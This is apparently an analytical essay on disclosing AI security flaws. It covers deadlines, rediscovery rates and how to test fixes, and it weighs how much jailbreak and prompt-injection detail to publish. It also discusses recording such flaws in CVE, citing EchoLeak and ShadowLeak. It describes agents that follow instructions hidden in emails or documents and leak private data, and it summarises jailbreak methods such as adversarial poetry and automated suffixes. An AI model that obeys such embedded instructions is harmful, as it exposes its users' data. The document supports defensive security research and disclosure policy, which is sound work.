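Anthropic says it made the change because others are rediscovering flaws faster. A 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but when one AI model can find a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figures.

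A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose other people find a given flaw at a constant rate r per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is

1 − exp(−rT)

The table uses two illustrative rates, neither of which anyone has measured for flaws in AI.

| Days | r = 0.002 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| 45 | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| 60 | 11.3% | 45.1% |
| 90 | 16.5% | 59.3% |

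At the lower rate, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has about a one in six chance of being rediscovered, a risk many vendors would accept. At the higher rate, somebody else will probably find it within that time.

The lower rate is close to what researchers measured before AI could find many flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that a second person reported the same flaw within three months for 9.5% of serious flaws in the Chrome browser and 20.2% of those in Android, or about 0.0011 and 0.0025 per day. A study by the research organisation RAND, published at about the same time, put the figure below 1% in 90 days, but its sample was meant to resemble the flaws a government might keep for spying.

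Evidence for a higher rate today is mostly anecdotal. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, now have more than one reporter. If all the duplicates arrived within 90 days, the rate would be about 0.0045, but Bagnall doesn't give a period. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security company Calif found it with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found it independently.

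Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery makes short deadlines look better than they are. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month. For Chrome, the share of flaws rediscovered was 6.9% after one month and 9.5% after three, so a 30-day limit would have cut rediscovery by only 2.6 percentage points compared with a three-month one. At a constant rate with the same three-month total, the reduction would have been 6.2 points. Presumably several people find the easy flaws almost at once, and the rest are hard to find. The real reduction may be somewhat larger than 2.6 points, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch exists, which hides later rediscoveries.

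These counts also include only people who reported what they found. Criminals don't report flaws, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher, but many people who rediscover a flaw pose no danger.

None of the figures cover jailbreaks or prompt injections. People could rediscover these flaws faster, since anyone with an account can try a new wording in plain English, but that is a guess.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives two further reasons for Project Zero's change. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate with vendors over each one. Attackers can also use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so it is pointless to keep the details private while users install the patch. Anthropic evidently doesn't fully agree, since it still plans to wait 30 days after a patch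 before publishing full technical details. Because attackers can work out flaws from patches so quickly, Bagnall concludes that it has become more important for everybody to patch at the same time.

The argument about patches is much weaker for hosted AI models, because an attacker can't download the old and new versions to compare them, and the vendor can update every customer at once. But hosted models may have an equivalent of what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", the delay when a component's maker has a fix but the makers of finished products haven't yet included it. If an email assistant still runs on an older version of a provider's model, a fix to the newest version won't protect the assistant's users.

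### The harm of publishing before a fix

A shorter deadline reduces the risk of rediscovery only if it makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner. Suppose a vendor needs 80 days whatever the deadline, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody else finds the flaw. With a 90-day deadline, there is a 55% chance that somebody else finds it before the fix is ready. With a 30-day deadline, the flaw is public for 50 days before the fix is ready. The second outcome is worse unless users can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature.

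Publishing a flaw can be very harmful. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw increased by several orders of magnitude after it became public. However, attackers ignore most flaws. Among the large US companies in Mosk's study, attackers exploited only about 1.4% of flaws within a month of publication, including flaws they were already using. The share could be higher for flaws published without a patch. If most of the harm comes from a few flaws, a short general deadline with rare exceptions makes sense.

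There is some evidence that well-resourced vendors can keep up when more flaws are reported. Mosk studied companies, such as Apple and Microsoft, that Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access, and vendors still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

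Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, seem to be struggling. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws maintainers fix within 90 days, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But the company also acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave those projects another 30 days. If it enforces the new deadline more strictly than the old one, it may publish many flaws that nobody has fixed.

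Rediscovery is therefore a good reason to ask vendors to work faster, but it doesn't justify publishing on day 30 regardless of what the vendor has done. The right deadline also depends on how long a fix takes, which varies a lot for AI.

### What counts as a fix

The main ways to fix a flaw in a model are to add a filter, retrain the model, narrow its permissions or change the interface. One example of such a flaw is an AI agent that uploads private files because of an instruction hidden in a shared document. The times given here are rough estimates.

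A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or what comes out. The vendor could block the exact wording of the hidden instruction within hours. A filter that recognises similar instructions might take a few weeks, because the vendor has to collect examples and make sure the filter doesn't block too many ordinary documents. Anthropic's filter for Claude Fable 5 took less than three weeks, but the company had an unusually strong incentive to hurry.

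Retraining changes the model's parameters so that the model itself ignores such instructions. It may help against wordings that nobody has tried yet, but the vendor has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. This could take months, and a vendor may prefer to wait for its next model. The improvement can disappear in a later version, so the researcher should keep the test and run it again when a new model comes out.

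The vendor can also narrow the agent's permissions without changing the model, for example by preventing the agent from uploading files to any address the user hasn't approved. This restriction is ordinary code, which might take a few days to write and a week or two to test. It works however the attacker words the instruction. But users have to approve more actions, and if they see many requests, they may start approving them without reading them.

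A change to the interface alters what people can send to the model or see from it. For the agent, the vendor could remove invisible text from documents before the model reads them. For a spam filter, the vendor could stop showing outsiders each message's score. Such changes may take only days to write, but the vendor may need to give weeks or months of notice to customers who have built software around the old interface.

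Thirty days is therefore enough for most filters and permission changes, but often too short for retraining. When retraining will take longer, the researcher can ask the vendor to put a temporary protection in place by the deadline. Anthropic similarly asks for "a patch or mitigation" within seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

Transluce's 60-day deadline seems a sensible default for most hosted AI products. It leaves about a month to change a filter or permission, and another month to test the change and close any gaps. A researcher who learns that somebody else has found the same flaw should shorten the deadline.

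### Repeating the attack

Suppose the vendor announces on day 28 that it has fixed the agent. The researcher opens the original document and asks for a summary, and the agent leaves the private files alone. This single test is weak evidence of a fix, because the attack originally worked in only 6 of 20 attempts. Even an unchanged agent would pass about 70% of the time.

The obvious answer is to repeat the attack. If it still succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the attempts are independent. The researcher wants this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

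n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 299 attempts that all fail. If the true rate were above 1%, 299 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes only 29 failures, while ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995.

The researcher has to choose the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. If one attempt in 299 succeeds, it would be wrong to repeat the test until a set has no successes. A test that allows for one success needs 473 attempts to rule out the same 1% success rate.

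The more attempts an attacker gets, the lower the success rate the researcher needs to rule out. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who can try the same jailbreak 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this user's chance is below 5%, the researcher would need about 5,800 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is impractical by hand but practical with a script, if the vendor permits it.

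Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. If the product always picks the most likely next word, or reuses stored answers, 299 identical attempts may provide no more evidence than one. The vendor could have flagged the researcher's account, so a colleague should repeat some of the attempts from another account. The researcher should also test whether the agent still opens harmless documents, because an agent that refuses to open anything would pass the security test but be useless.

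### When attackers change the wording

Even if the attack fails 299 times in a row, the result applies only to the inputs the researcher tried. If the vendor has blocked only the exact sentence in the report, the original attack will fail every time, but a slightly different sentence may work as well as before.

Testing random variations helps, but less than the formula suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of wording the hidden instruction, and after the fix one always works and the other 999 never do. If a researcher picks a wording at random for each of 299 attempts, there is about a 74% chance that all 299 attempts fail. The researcher would correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, since it is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one working wording can use it on everybody.

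Researchers can detect a narrow fix by withholding some working attacks from the vendor, as Transluce sometimes does. A researcher with 40 working versions of an attack could send the vendor 30 and keep ten. If the fix stops all 30 but seven of the other ten still work, the vendor has blocked the examples without repairing the weakness. Withholding attacks leaves the vendor with fewer examples to learn from at first, so the researcher should send the remaining ten straight after the test.

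The researcher should also search for new attacks designed to get around the fix. According to Zorz, OpenAI's proposed process for critical flaws in widely used software includes using the most capable AI models to look for ways around a patch and for related flaws. This would suit a chatbot filter just as well, especially since adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences.

A search that finds nothing can't be expressed as a percentage, because each attempt builds on the last and another attacker might search differently. The researcher can only report the effort, for example that a named model wrote 5,000 rewordings over two days and none succeeded. Readers can then judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

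If the search finds a working version, the researcher must decide whether to give the vendor more time. In 2020 Project Zero decided that incomplete fixes would not get a new deadline. Security Magazine reported that the team would tell the vendor and add the details to the existing report, even if that report was already public. This rule stops vendors from gaining time with a token patch. But for AI, it could mean publishing a working attack on the day the researcher finds it, because almost no filter stops every variation.

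A short second embargo would be better if the fix stopped the original attack and most of the versions the researcher had kept back. The 14 days that Anthropic allows vendors who are making progress would be reasonable. A vendor that blocked only the sentence in the report shouldn't get the extra time.

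## Choosing what to publish

When the embargo ends, the researcher must decide how much of the attack to make public. A paper on an AI agent that uploads private files could report only that the flaw exists, or it could include the hidden instruction that triggers the upload and a program that writes more such instructions. Most extra details help both defenders and attackers, but to different degrees.

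### Five levels of detail

| What the researcher publishes | What defenders gain | What other researchers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existence of a flaw | A reason to switch off a feature or press for a fix | A topic to investigate, but nothing to check | A hint about where to look |
| The general method | Enough to look for the weakness in their own products | An idea to build on | A head start, which is large if the method is easy to imitate |
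| Redacted examples | A rough idea of what to watch for | Some help in judging whether the claim is plausible | Little beyond the general method |
| Working inputs | Test cases for a filter or other fix | The means to repeat the experiment | An attack that works until the vendor blocks it |
| Full code | A supply of new test cases | The means to repeat, correct and extend the work | A supply of new attacks after the vendor blocks the old ones |

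Announcing only that a flaw exists is useful when people can act without knowing the details. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of naming the vendor, the product and the relevant dates within about a week of reporting a flaw. It wanted to alert companies that build on the vendor's software and would need to pass on the fix. Willis did not expect this to help attackers, because Project Zero would release no technical details or attack code until the deadline.

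A recent disclosure about flaws outside AI products revealed even less. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but organisations could still respond by moving to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The disadvantage of such an announcement is that outsiders can't check it.

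Describing the general method often gives away more of a jailbreak than of an ordinary software flaw. An attacker who hears that a browser mishandles memory may still have weeks of work to do, whereas many jailbreaks are written in plain language that anyone can imitate. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 20 handwritten prompts that succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. They printed a harmless poem about baking a cake in place of the real prompts, eight of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. According to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*, the team told Wired that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public".

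Redacting the poems kept their exact wording private, but anyone who has read the title can try writing one. The redaction also prevented other researchers from repeating the main test. They could come closer to repeating a second experiment, in which a model rewrote 1,200 prompts from an existing benchmark as poems and about 43% succeeded, but that experiment also used five of the withheld poems as examples of style.

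In one of the more open releases, the organisers of a prompt injection contest published more than 460,000 raw submissions, including failed ones, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) acknowledges that the collection could help people develop stronger attacks on real products, but the organisers thought defenders needed a wide variety of attacks to test against. The contestants had attacked a simulated email program. In the second round, nobody beat all its defences combined when it ran on GPT-4o mini, one of the models used.

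Much attack text is already public. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, merged twenty datasets that anyone could download. Publishing one more old prompt therefore gives attackers very little, but a new prompt that works on a current product is much more useful to them.

Software that generates prompts can be more useful to an attacker than the prompts themselves, because it can produce new ones after the vendor blocks the old ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed withheld their prompts but released their generator. It might have been more cautious to publish the prompts and withhold the generator.

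### How much researchers release

Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the 80 language-technology security papers in their survey had no usable code. Some papers offered none, while others linked to a page that no longer existed or to a repository containing only a description. Authors in this field often justify publishing an attack as a way to raise awareness, but without usable code, defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test a product against it. The 36% includes broken links, which seem more likely to result from neglect than caution, so it doesn't show how many authors withheld code for safety.

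Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on penetration-testing agents and found that 21 released their code and another six printed the prompts without the full code. Half the papers therefore gave attackers something they could use directly, although these agents attack ordinary networks rather than AI models. Only four withheld or restricted the code explicitly for security reasons, and the other 23 didn't mention availability.

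Papers that withheld everything were no more helpful to defenders than papers that released something. Happe and Cito counted 27 papers in each group, and four in each reported a concrete countermeasure. But in the group that released nothing, the only countermeasure was the withholding itself. All four papers that gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers had released code or prompts. Papers that released something also mentioned possible misuse more often (19 of 27, compared with 12 of 27).

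These groups are small, and most authors in the second group never explained why they had released nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence about deliberate secrecy. It does show that missing code isn't a reliable sign of a careful author.

### The argument over secrecy

Lent and colleagues report that security researchers have largely rejected secrecy as a defence. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a determined reader can often rebuild an attack from a description. Lent and colleagues argue that criminals will always make time for this, while defenders are busy with other work. Suppose, for example, that rebuilding an attack takes 40 hours. Fifty companies that each rebuild it to test their products will spend 2,000 hours in total, while one criminal can spend 40 hours and sell the result to other criminals.

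This argument is convincing for skilled attackers but overlooks people who can't rebuild an attack themselves. In Schneier's graph, danger jumps when someone writes an exploit because unskilled people can then use it. Coding agents have probably weakened both sides of the argument by making it easier for anyone to rebuild an attack from a paper.

Secrecy also blocks replication. If the prompts and code are private, other researchers can't check whether a high success rate came from a faulty judge or whether the attack still works on a newer model. Secrecy creates false confidence too, because a company that can't get strong attacks will test its defence on weak ones. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had looked secure because they were tested on weak attacks.

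The argument for openness is weaker for open-weight models, because a working attack on copies that nobody can patch may stay useful for years. Lent and colleagues do not settle whether or how researchers should disclose such flaws.

The risk of publishing an attack depends largely on the kind of attack. A published jailbreak mainly saves effort for people who don't know how to retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. But if a company builds an email assistant on an old open-weight model, a published prompt injection could expose its customers to attack until the company replaces the model or limits what the assistant can do.

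If the researcher publishes nothing, that company won't know about the danger, and the researcher can't write to every company that uses the model. The best compromise is usually to publish the weakness, the affected versions and any protections that work outside the model, but not the inputs that make the attack work.

### Dangerous answers and private tests

Jailbreak researchers also have to decide whether to publish the model's output. An ordinary exploit becomes harmless once everyone installs the patch, but accurate instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous after the vendor blocks the jailbreak that produced them. Transluce's exception for dangerous information mainly covers this kind of material.

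Researchers can usually show that an attack works without publishing the model's harmful answer. They can publish a specialist's rating of its accuracy, or show that the same technique works on a forbidden but fairly harmless request. If researchers withhold both the prompt and the answer, they should let an independent expert see the originals, because readers have nothing to check.

Researchers also withhold inputs to keep a test useful. Once a list of attacks is public, a vendor can train its model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against others. Transluce withholds some attack prompts for this reason. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a collection of 4,700 attacks from a public contest, covering 44 settings in which agents work. The organisers intended to keep the collection as a private leaderboard and update it through further contests.

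Outsiders can't judge whether the attacks in a private test are realistic, and the organisers decide who gets tested. If the list of attacks leaks, scores may improve only because developers have prepared for those attacks, and it could take a long time for anyone to notice.

### From full release to staged release

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced an automated way to produce jailbreaks. The researchers published the method, the code and a website with examples they chose because the answers were too vague or indirect to do much harm.

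Zou and colleagues acknowledged that people could use their work to generate harmful content but thought it right to "disclose this research in full". They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. People were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, so the additional harm seemed small for the time being. Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as people began to let language models act autonomously.

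Before publishing, the researchers told the companies whose chatbots they had attacked. Zico Kolter, one of them, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had had time to block the exact attacks in the paper but not such attacks in general, according to Fast Company Middle East. On 27 July, Willison (2023) tried one of the published examples on ChatGPT, and it still worked. Fast Company Middle East printed an example in its own article, so withdrawing the website would soon have achieved little.

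Blocking the examples would not have solved the problem, because anyone with the code could make more. Deccan Herald's *Researchers poke holes in safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots* quotes Kolter as saying "There is no obvious solution". A longer embargo might have protected users from the printed examples, but it could hardly have lasted until somebody solved the general problem. Researchers had already been trying to solve it for image classifiers for nearly ten years.

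The decision was reasonable in 2023 because chatbots could do less damage than today's agents, and the release gave other researchers a method to test and improve. Bisconti and colleagues, among others, cite it as an example of an automated attack, but citations can't show whether criminals also used it.

Three of the same researchers, Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and Kolter, later took part in a much more restricted release. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful prompt injections from a public contest and gave different groups different parts of the data:

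| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| The public | A test kit without the attacks, and 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model in the study |
| AI companies taking part | All the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK and US government AI institutes | The full data |
| Other researchers, on request | Tests against a selected set of 2,679 attacks |

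The companies could start fixing the flaws while the public saw few working attacks. But the only attacks Dziemian and colleagues published were against an open-weight model, and nobody can patch its existing copies. Anyone running an agent on that model may therefore be more exposed than the large companies' customers. The danger is probably modest, because contestants wrote each attack for a particular invented scenario and could see the whole conversation beforehand.

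Zou and his colleagues may not have changed their minds about the 2023 release. Prompt injections harm an agent's users, and the new study had co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have an interest in keeping attacks on their models private. Those companies can also train on the attacks they received, which makes the same attacks less useful for testing their models later. New contests help by producing new attacks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists several more rounds up to August 2026.

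Researchers can also publish in stages. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), another study of prompt injection, at first reported only overall success rates. The team is withholding its dataset and the details of attacks on particular products until every affected vendor has received a report and had a standard period to fix the flaw. In the meantime, vetted researchers can request a detector and a program that generates attack templates, but not finished attacks on the products in the study. Defenders can use these tools during the embargo, though vetting can exclude independent researchers who have no university or company to vouch for them.

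### What a disclosure statement should contain

Lent and colleagues recommend that authors describe any contact with vendors in the paper itself and explain any decision to withhold code. They add that authors who consider their code too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish the attack at all. Happe and Cito want authors to list the harms that remain and consider how better models could change the risk. A disclosure statement that follows this advice, and also lets readers check what happened, would contain:

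- whom the researchers told and when, or why they told nobody;
- how each vendor responded, and how the researchers tested any fix;
- what they published, what they withheld and why;
- who can request the withheld material, and when the researchers plan to release it, if ever;
- what users and defenders can do now;
- which harms remain, and whether more capable models could make them worse.

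## Recording AI flaws so that others can use them

After a vendor fixes a flaw, customers can use a public record to check whether they were exposed, and researchers can use it to check whether the next flaw they find is new. There is a standard format for recording flaws in ordinary software, which security tools can read. It works fairly well for a data leak from an AI assistant, but it omits much of what another researcher would need to repeat the attack, and it is poorly suited to describing jailbreaks.

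### The standard record

Publicly known software vulnerabilities go into Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue started in 1999 and maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Each entry has a unique identifier, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE authorises other organisations, including many vendors, to assign identifiers within their own area as numbering authorities. An entry needs only an identifier, the affected products, a description and a reference, according to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services*.

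Three other systems developed around the catalogue in the mid-2000s, as Cattell and colleagues explain. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a standard way to name products, so a company can check a catalogue entry against a list of the software it runs. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying mistake, such as SQL injection, where a program lets an attacker's text act as a database command. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts the answers to a few questions, such as whether the victim has to click on anything, into a severity score from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) combines all this information and often adds its own score.

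### EchoLeak's entry, field by field

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker outside the company sent an employee an email containing instructions. Copilot followed them, retrieved data from outside that email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could see. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it in its title as the first real-world prompt injection that needed no click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the service and knew of no attacks on customers.

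The table goes through the entry as GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, reproduces it.

| Field | EchoLeak's entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | Well |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Well |
| Version | A dash | Customers never see a version of a hosted service |
| Description | "Ai command injection" lets an attacker obtain information over a network | Doesn't mention the email |
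| Weakness class | CWE-74, a broad class for injection flaws | Too general |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the NVD | Disputed |
| Model, success rate | Nothing | The format has no field for either |
| Other affected products | None | Doesn't show whether anyone tested other assistants |

A reader can't tell from this whether the malicious email worked every time or one time in 50. The entry links to Microsoft's advisory and Aim's page, so a patient reader may find more there, but a program that scans thousands of entries won't. The title is little help either, because Microsoft gave another Copilot flaw the same title four months later.

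The format works much better for software that customers install. GitLab, a platform for managing code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (a discussion thread about the code). Its entry lists the affected versions and the three updates that fix them, and is filed under the Common Weakness Enumeration category *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Another entry covers Windsurf, a coding tool that followed instructions hidden in a file name. That entry names the model (SWE-1) only in the free-text description, so nobody can reliably search for other flaws involving the same model.

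The problem with weakness classes is more how people use them than the format. A specific class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, already existed, and GitLab used it in February 2025, four months before EchoLeak's entry appeared. But in August 2025 INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection. EchoLeak's entry now gives CWE-74, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss one of the best-known prompt injections.

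The severity scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data, while the NVD judged that it did neither. If the NVD had agreed with Microsoft only that the attack reached beyond the component, its score would have been 8.6 instead of 7.5. Disagreement on this point will probably recur, because it is hard to say where the vulnerable component ends when an assistant reads across a whole company's files.

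Neither score reflects how often the attack works. CVSS rates an attack's complexity only as low or high. Both organisations chose "low", and "high" would have reduced the NVD's score to 5.9. An attack that works 30% of the time can therefore get the same score as one that works 3% of the time.

Some hosted flaws never enter the catalogue. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hidden text in an email made the agent send Gmail data to an attacker's web address. Under a policy published that November, OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, so whether a hosted AI flaw gets an entry depends partly on whose product it affects.

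### Counting the AI entries

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed a category for each entry and others criticised the choice. The system identified about 2,000 entries (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in software that AI products depend on. The rest, roughly 670 (0.52% of all entries), involved attacks on the AI itself, such as evasion or poisoning. Maugeri compared these with a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards agency, and found some types underrepresented.

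The small percentages make the result sensitive to mistakes. If the system wrongly placed 0.5% of the non-AI entries in the last group, that would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group contains. The agents also worked from descriptions that can be as short as EchoLeak's, and Maugeri recommends using the full advisories in future.

Other counts differ widely. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues found 2,130 AI-related entries in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in the whole period. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* used a much narrower definition and counted four in 2024 and 13 in part of 2025. Both reports come from companies that sell security products. A field in each entry recording whether the flaw is in a model, in an application's use of a model or in ordinary code would remove much of this disagreement.

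### Why the existing process might fail

In a position paper, Bieringer and colleagues argue that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI are "doomed to fail". One reason is that outsiders can't verify a report if the vendor keeps the vulnerable model secret, which it may do because the model is valuable intellectual property. The researchers suggest publishing the flaw on a substitute model instead, after a trusted independent organisation has confirmed that the substitute has the same weakness.

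Another reason is that most models are vulnerable to most attacks, but nobody has a standard way to determine whether an attack on one model will work on another. A catalogue could end up with either one entry that covers nearly every model or thousands of almost identical entries. Ownership is also unclear, because a weakness can come from training data, downloaded parameters or code, and each may have a different supplier. It is even less clear when an agent combines several models.

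The secrecy argument is the weakest of the three for flaws like EchoLeak. Much ordinary software is also secret, and outsiders verify its flaws by running the attack. Researchers didn't need Copilot's parameters to show that an email could extract data. Secrecy matters more for poisoning, because the evidence may be in training data that only the vendor can see. The arguments about generality and ownership are stronger, as CERT/CC's notice about gradient descent showed.

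Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists in 2024 about what a report should contain. The resulting reporting scheme borrows heavily from CVE. It keeps vulnerabilities separate from incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. It adds the exact model, its suppliers, the attacker's access, existing protections and whether other systems might be affected.

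When three of the researchers independently applied the scheme to five incidents, their answers overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed most about harm, and also about whether an incident would carry over to other systems. ChatGPT's answers overlapped with theirs by only about 55%. Early reviewers called the scheme bureaucratic and pointed out that a reporter may not know all the answers, so Bieringer and colleagues let reporters leave fields out.

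### Where people can send a report

The same researchers compared nine databases and collections in July 2026.

| Database | Entries | Covers AI security | Takes submissions from registered users | Links to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Yes | No | No |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Ordinary security only | Yes | Yes |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
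| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Yes | No | No |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | No | No | No |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Yes | No, but used anonymous reports | No |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Yes | No | Yes |

Only three of the nine take submissions from registered users, and one, Huntr, covers ordinary security flaws. The other two collect reproducible attacks, which suits a researcher with a working prompt better than a company that has just discovered an intruder. The public can also suggest entries for the AI Incident Database, although the comparison doesn't count it.

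Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports once the EU's AI Act and similar laws make reporting compulsory. But regulators may keep these reports confidential, in which case other vendors will learn little from them.

### Recording the damage instead of the mechanism

The opposing view is that a data leak is a vulnerability whatever caused it. CVE's definition supports this, because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and doesn't specify how. According to the security company Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group, formed in August 2024, similarly thought early on that a prompt injection that exposes personal data could get an identifier, but that merely getting past a detector generally would not qualify.

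NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further, arguing that a model should almost never get a CVE identifier. It compares a model to a database attacked through SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes on the attacker's text. It also argues that an entry has to help users identify and fix a specific problem, and that an entry saying a model is open to adversarial inputs only repeats what is true of all models. It makes a possible exception for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users can identify the bad file and delete it.

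Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) show that by October the working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and that it attributed most problems to applications rather than to models.

This approach works well for EchoLeak, since Microsoft could fix Copilot whatever model it used. It works less well when a provider releases a new model that follows hidden instructions more often than the old one. Every application built on the model becomes less safe at once, but the evidence is scattered across separate entries that may not name the model. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it benefits from a rule that places the fault outside the model.

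The distinction between leaks and detector bypasses can also leave a flaw without a CVE identifier even when customers would surely call it a vulnerability. In 2019 researchers found a general way to get malware past a detector made by the security company Cylance. CERT/CC published a notice, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

### Comparing behaviour with the vendor's stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues propose a middle course, coordinated flaw disclosure, which would cover the Cylance case. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor would publish both in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The intent should include measurable targets, such as a maximum miss rate of 10% for a malware detector. The scope would list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix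 within a year.

A researcher would submit example inputs, the outputs they produced and an explanation of how these contradict the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data without publishing it. If the report was accepted, the examples would go into an automatic test to be rerun on later versions. Ordinary records don't provide for this retesting.

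The obvious weakness is that vendors write their own cards, so a vendor could declare all prompt injections out of scope. Cattell and colleagues give "prompt injections are out of scope" as sample wording for a model without protections. To address this weakness, they propose a "common use" clause. If enough people use a general-purpose model for, say, medical questions, that use comes into scope even if the vendor never intended it.

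Another difficulty is that a system can have a serious flaw and still meet an average target. Suppose a spam filter's card sets a target of catching 99% of spam, and a researcher finds a trick that gets any message through. As long as few spammers use the trick, the filter still meets its target. To cover this case, the card would also need a target for how the filter should perform against someone trying to beat it.

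### Which parts carry over

| Part of the record | For flaws in AI |
|---|---|
| Identifier, dates, credit and links | Carry over unchanged |
| Weakness class | Carries over for ordinary bugs; prompt injection has its own class, which vendors need to use |
| Affected product | Needs the model, the exact snapshot and the agent's permissions |
| Severity score | Works for stolen data, but needs a success rate beside it |
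| Evidence | Needs the number of attempts and successes, and the test dates |
| Fix | Needs the type of fix and the results of later tests |
| A weakness that most models share | No good counterpart |
| Behaviour that breaks the vendor's promises but no security goal | No counterpart |
| A jailbreak's benefit to attackers | No counterpart in CVSS |

If a hidden instruction makes an agent upload private files, the added fields might list the model snapshot, the attack's success rate (6 of 20 attempts with confirmation steps switched on), and the results for two other assistants. They might also record that the vendor now blocks uploads to unapproved addresses and that the attack failed 299 times in a row after that change. The standard flaw report that Longpre and co-authors proposed has fields for some of the same details.

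Including a working test also helps, according to CSET, because defenders may have to try the attack to know whether their own copy of a model is affected. With an ordinary vulnerability, they can often check a version number instead.

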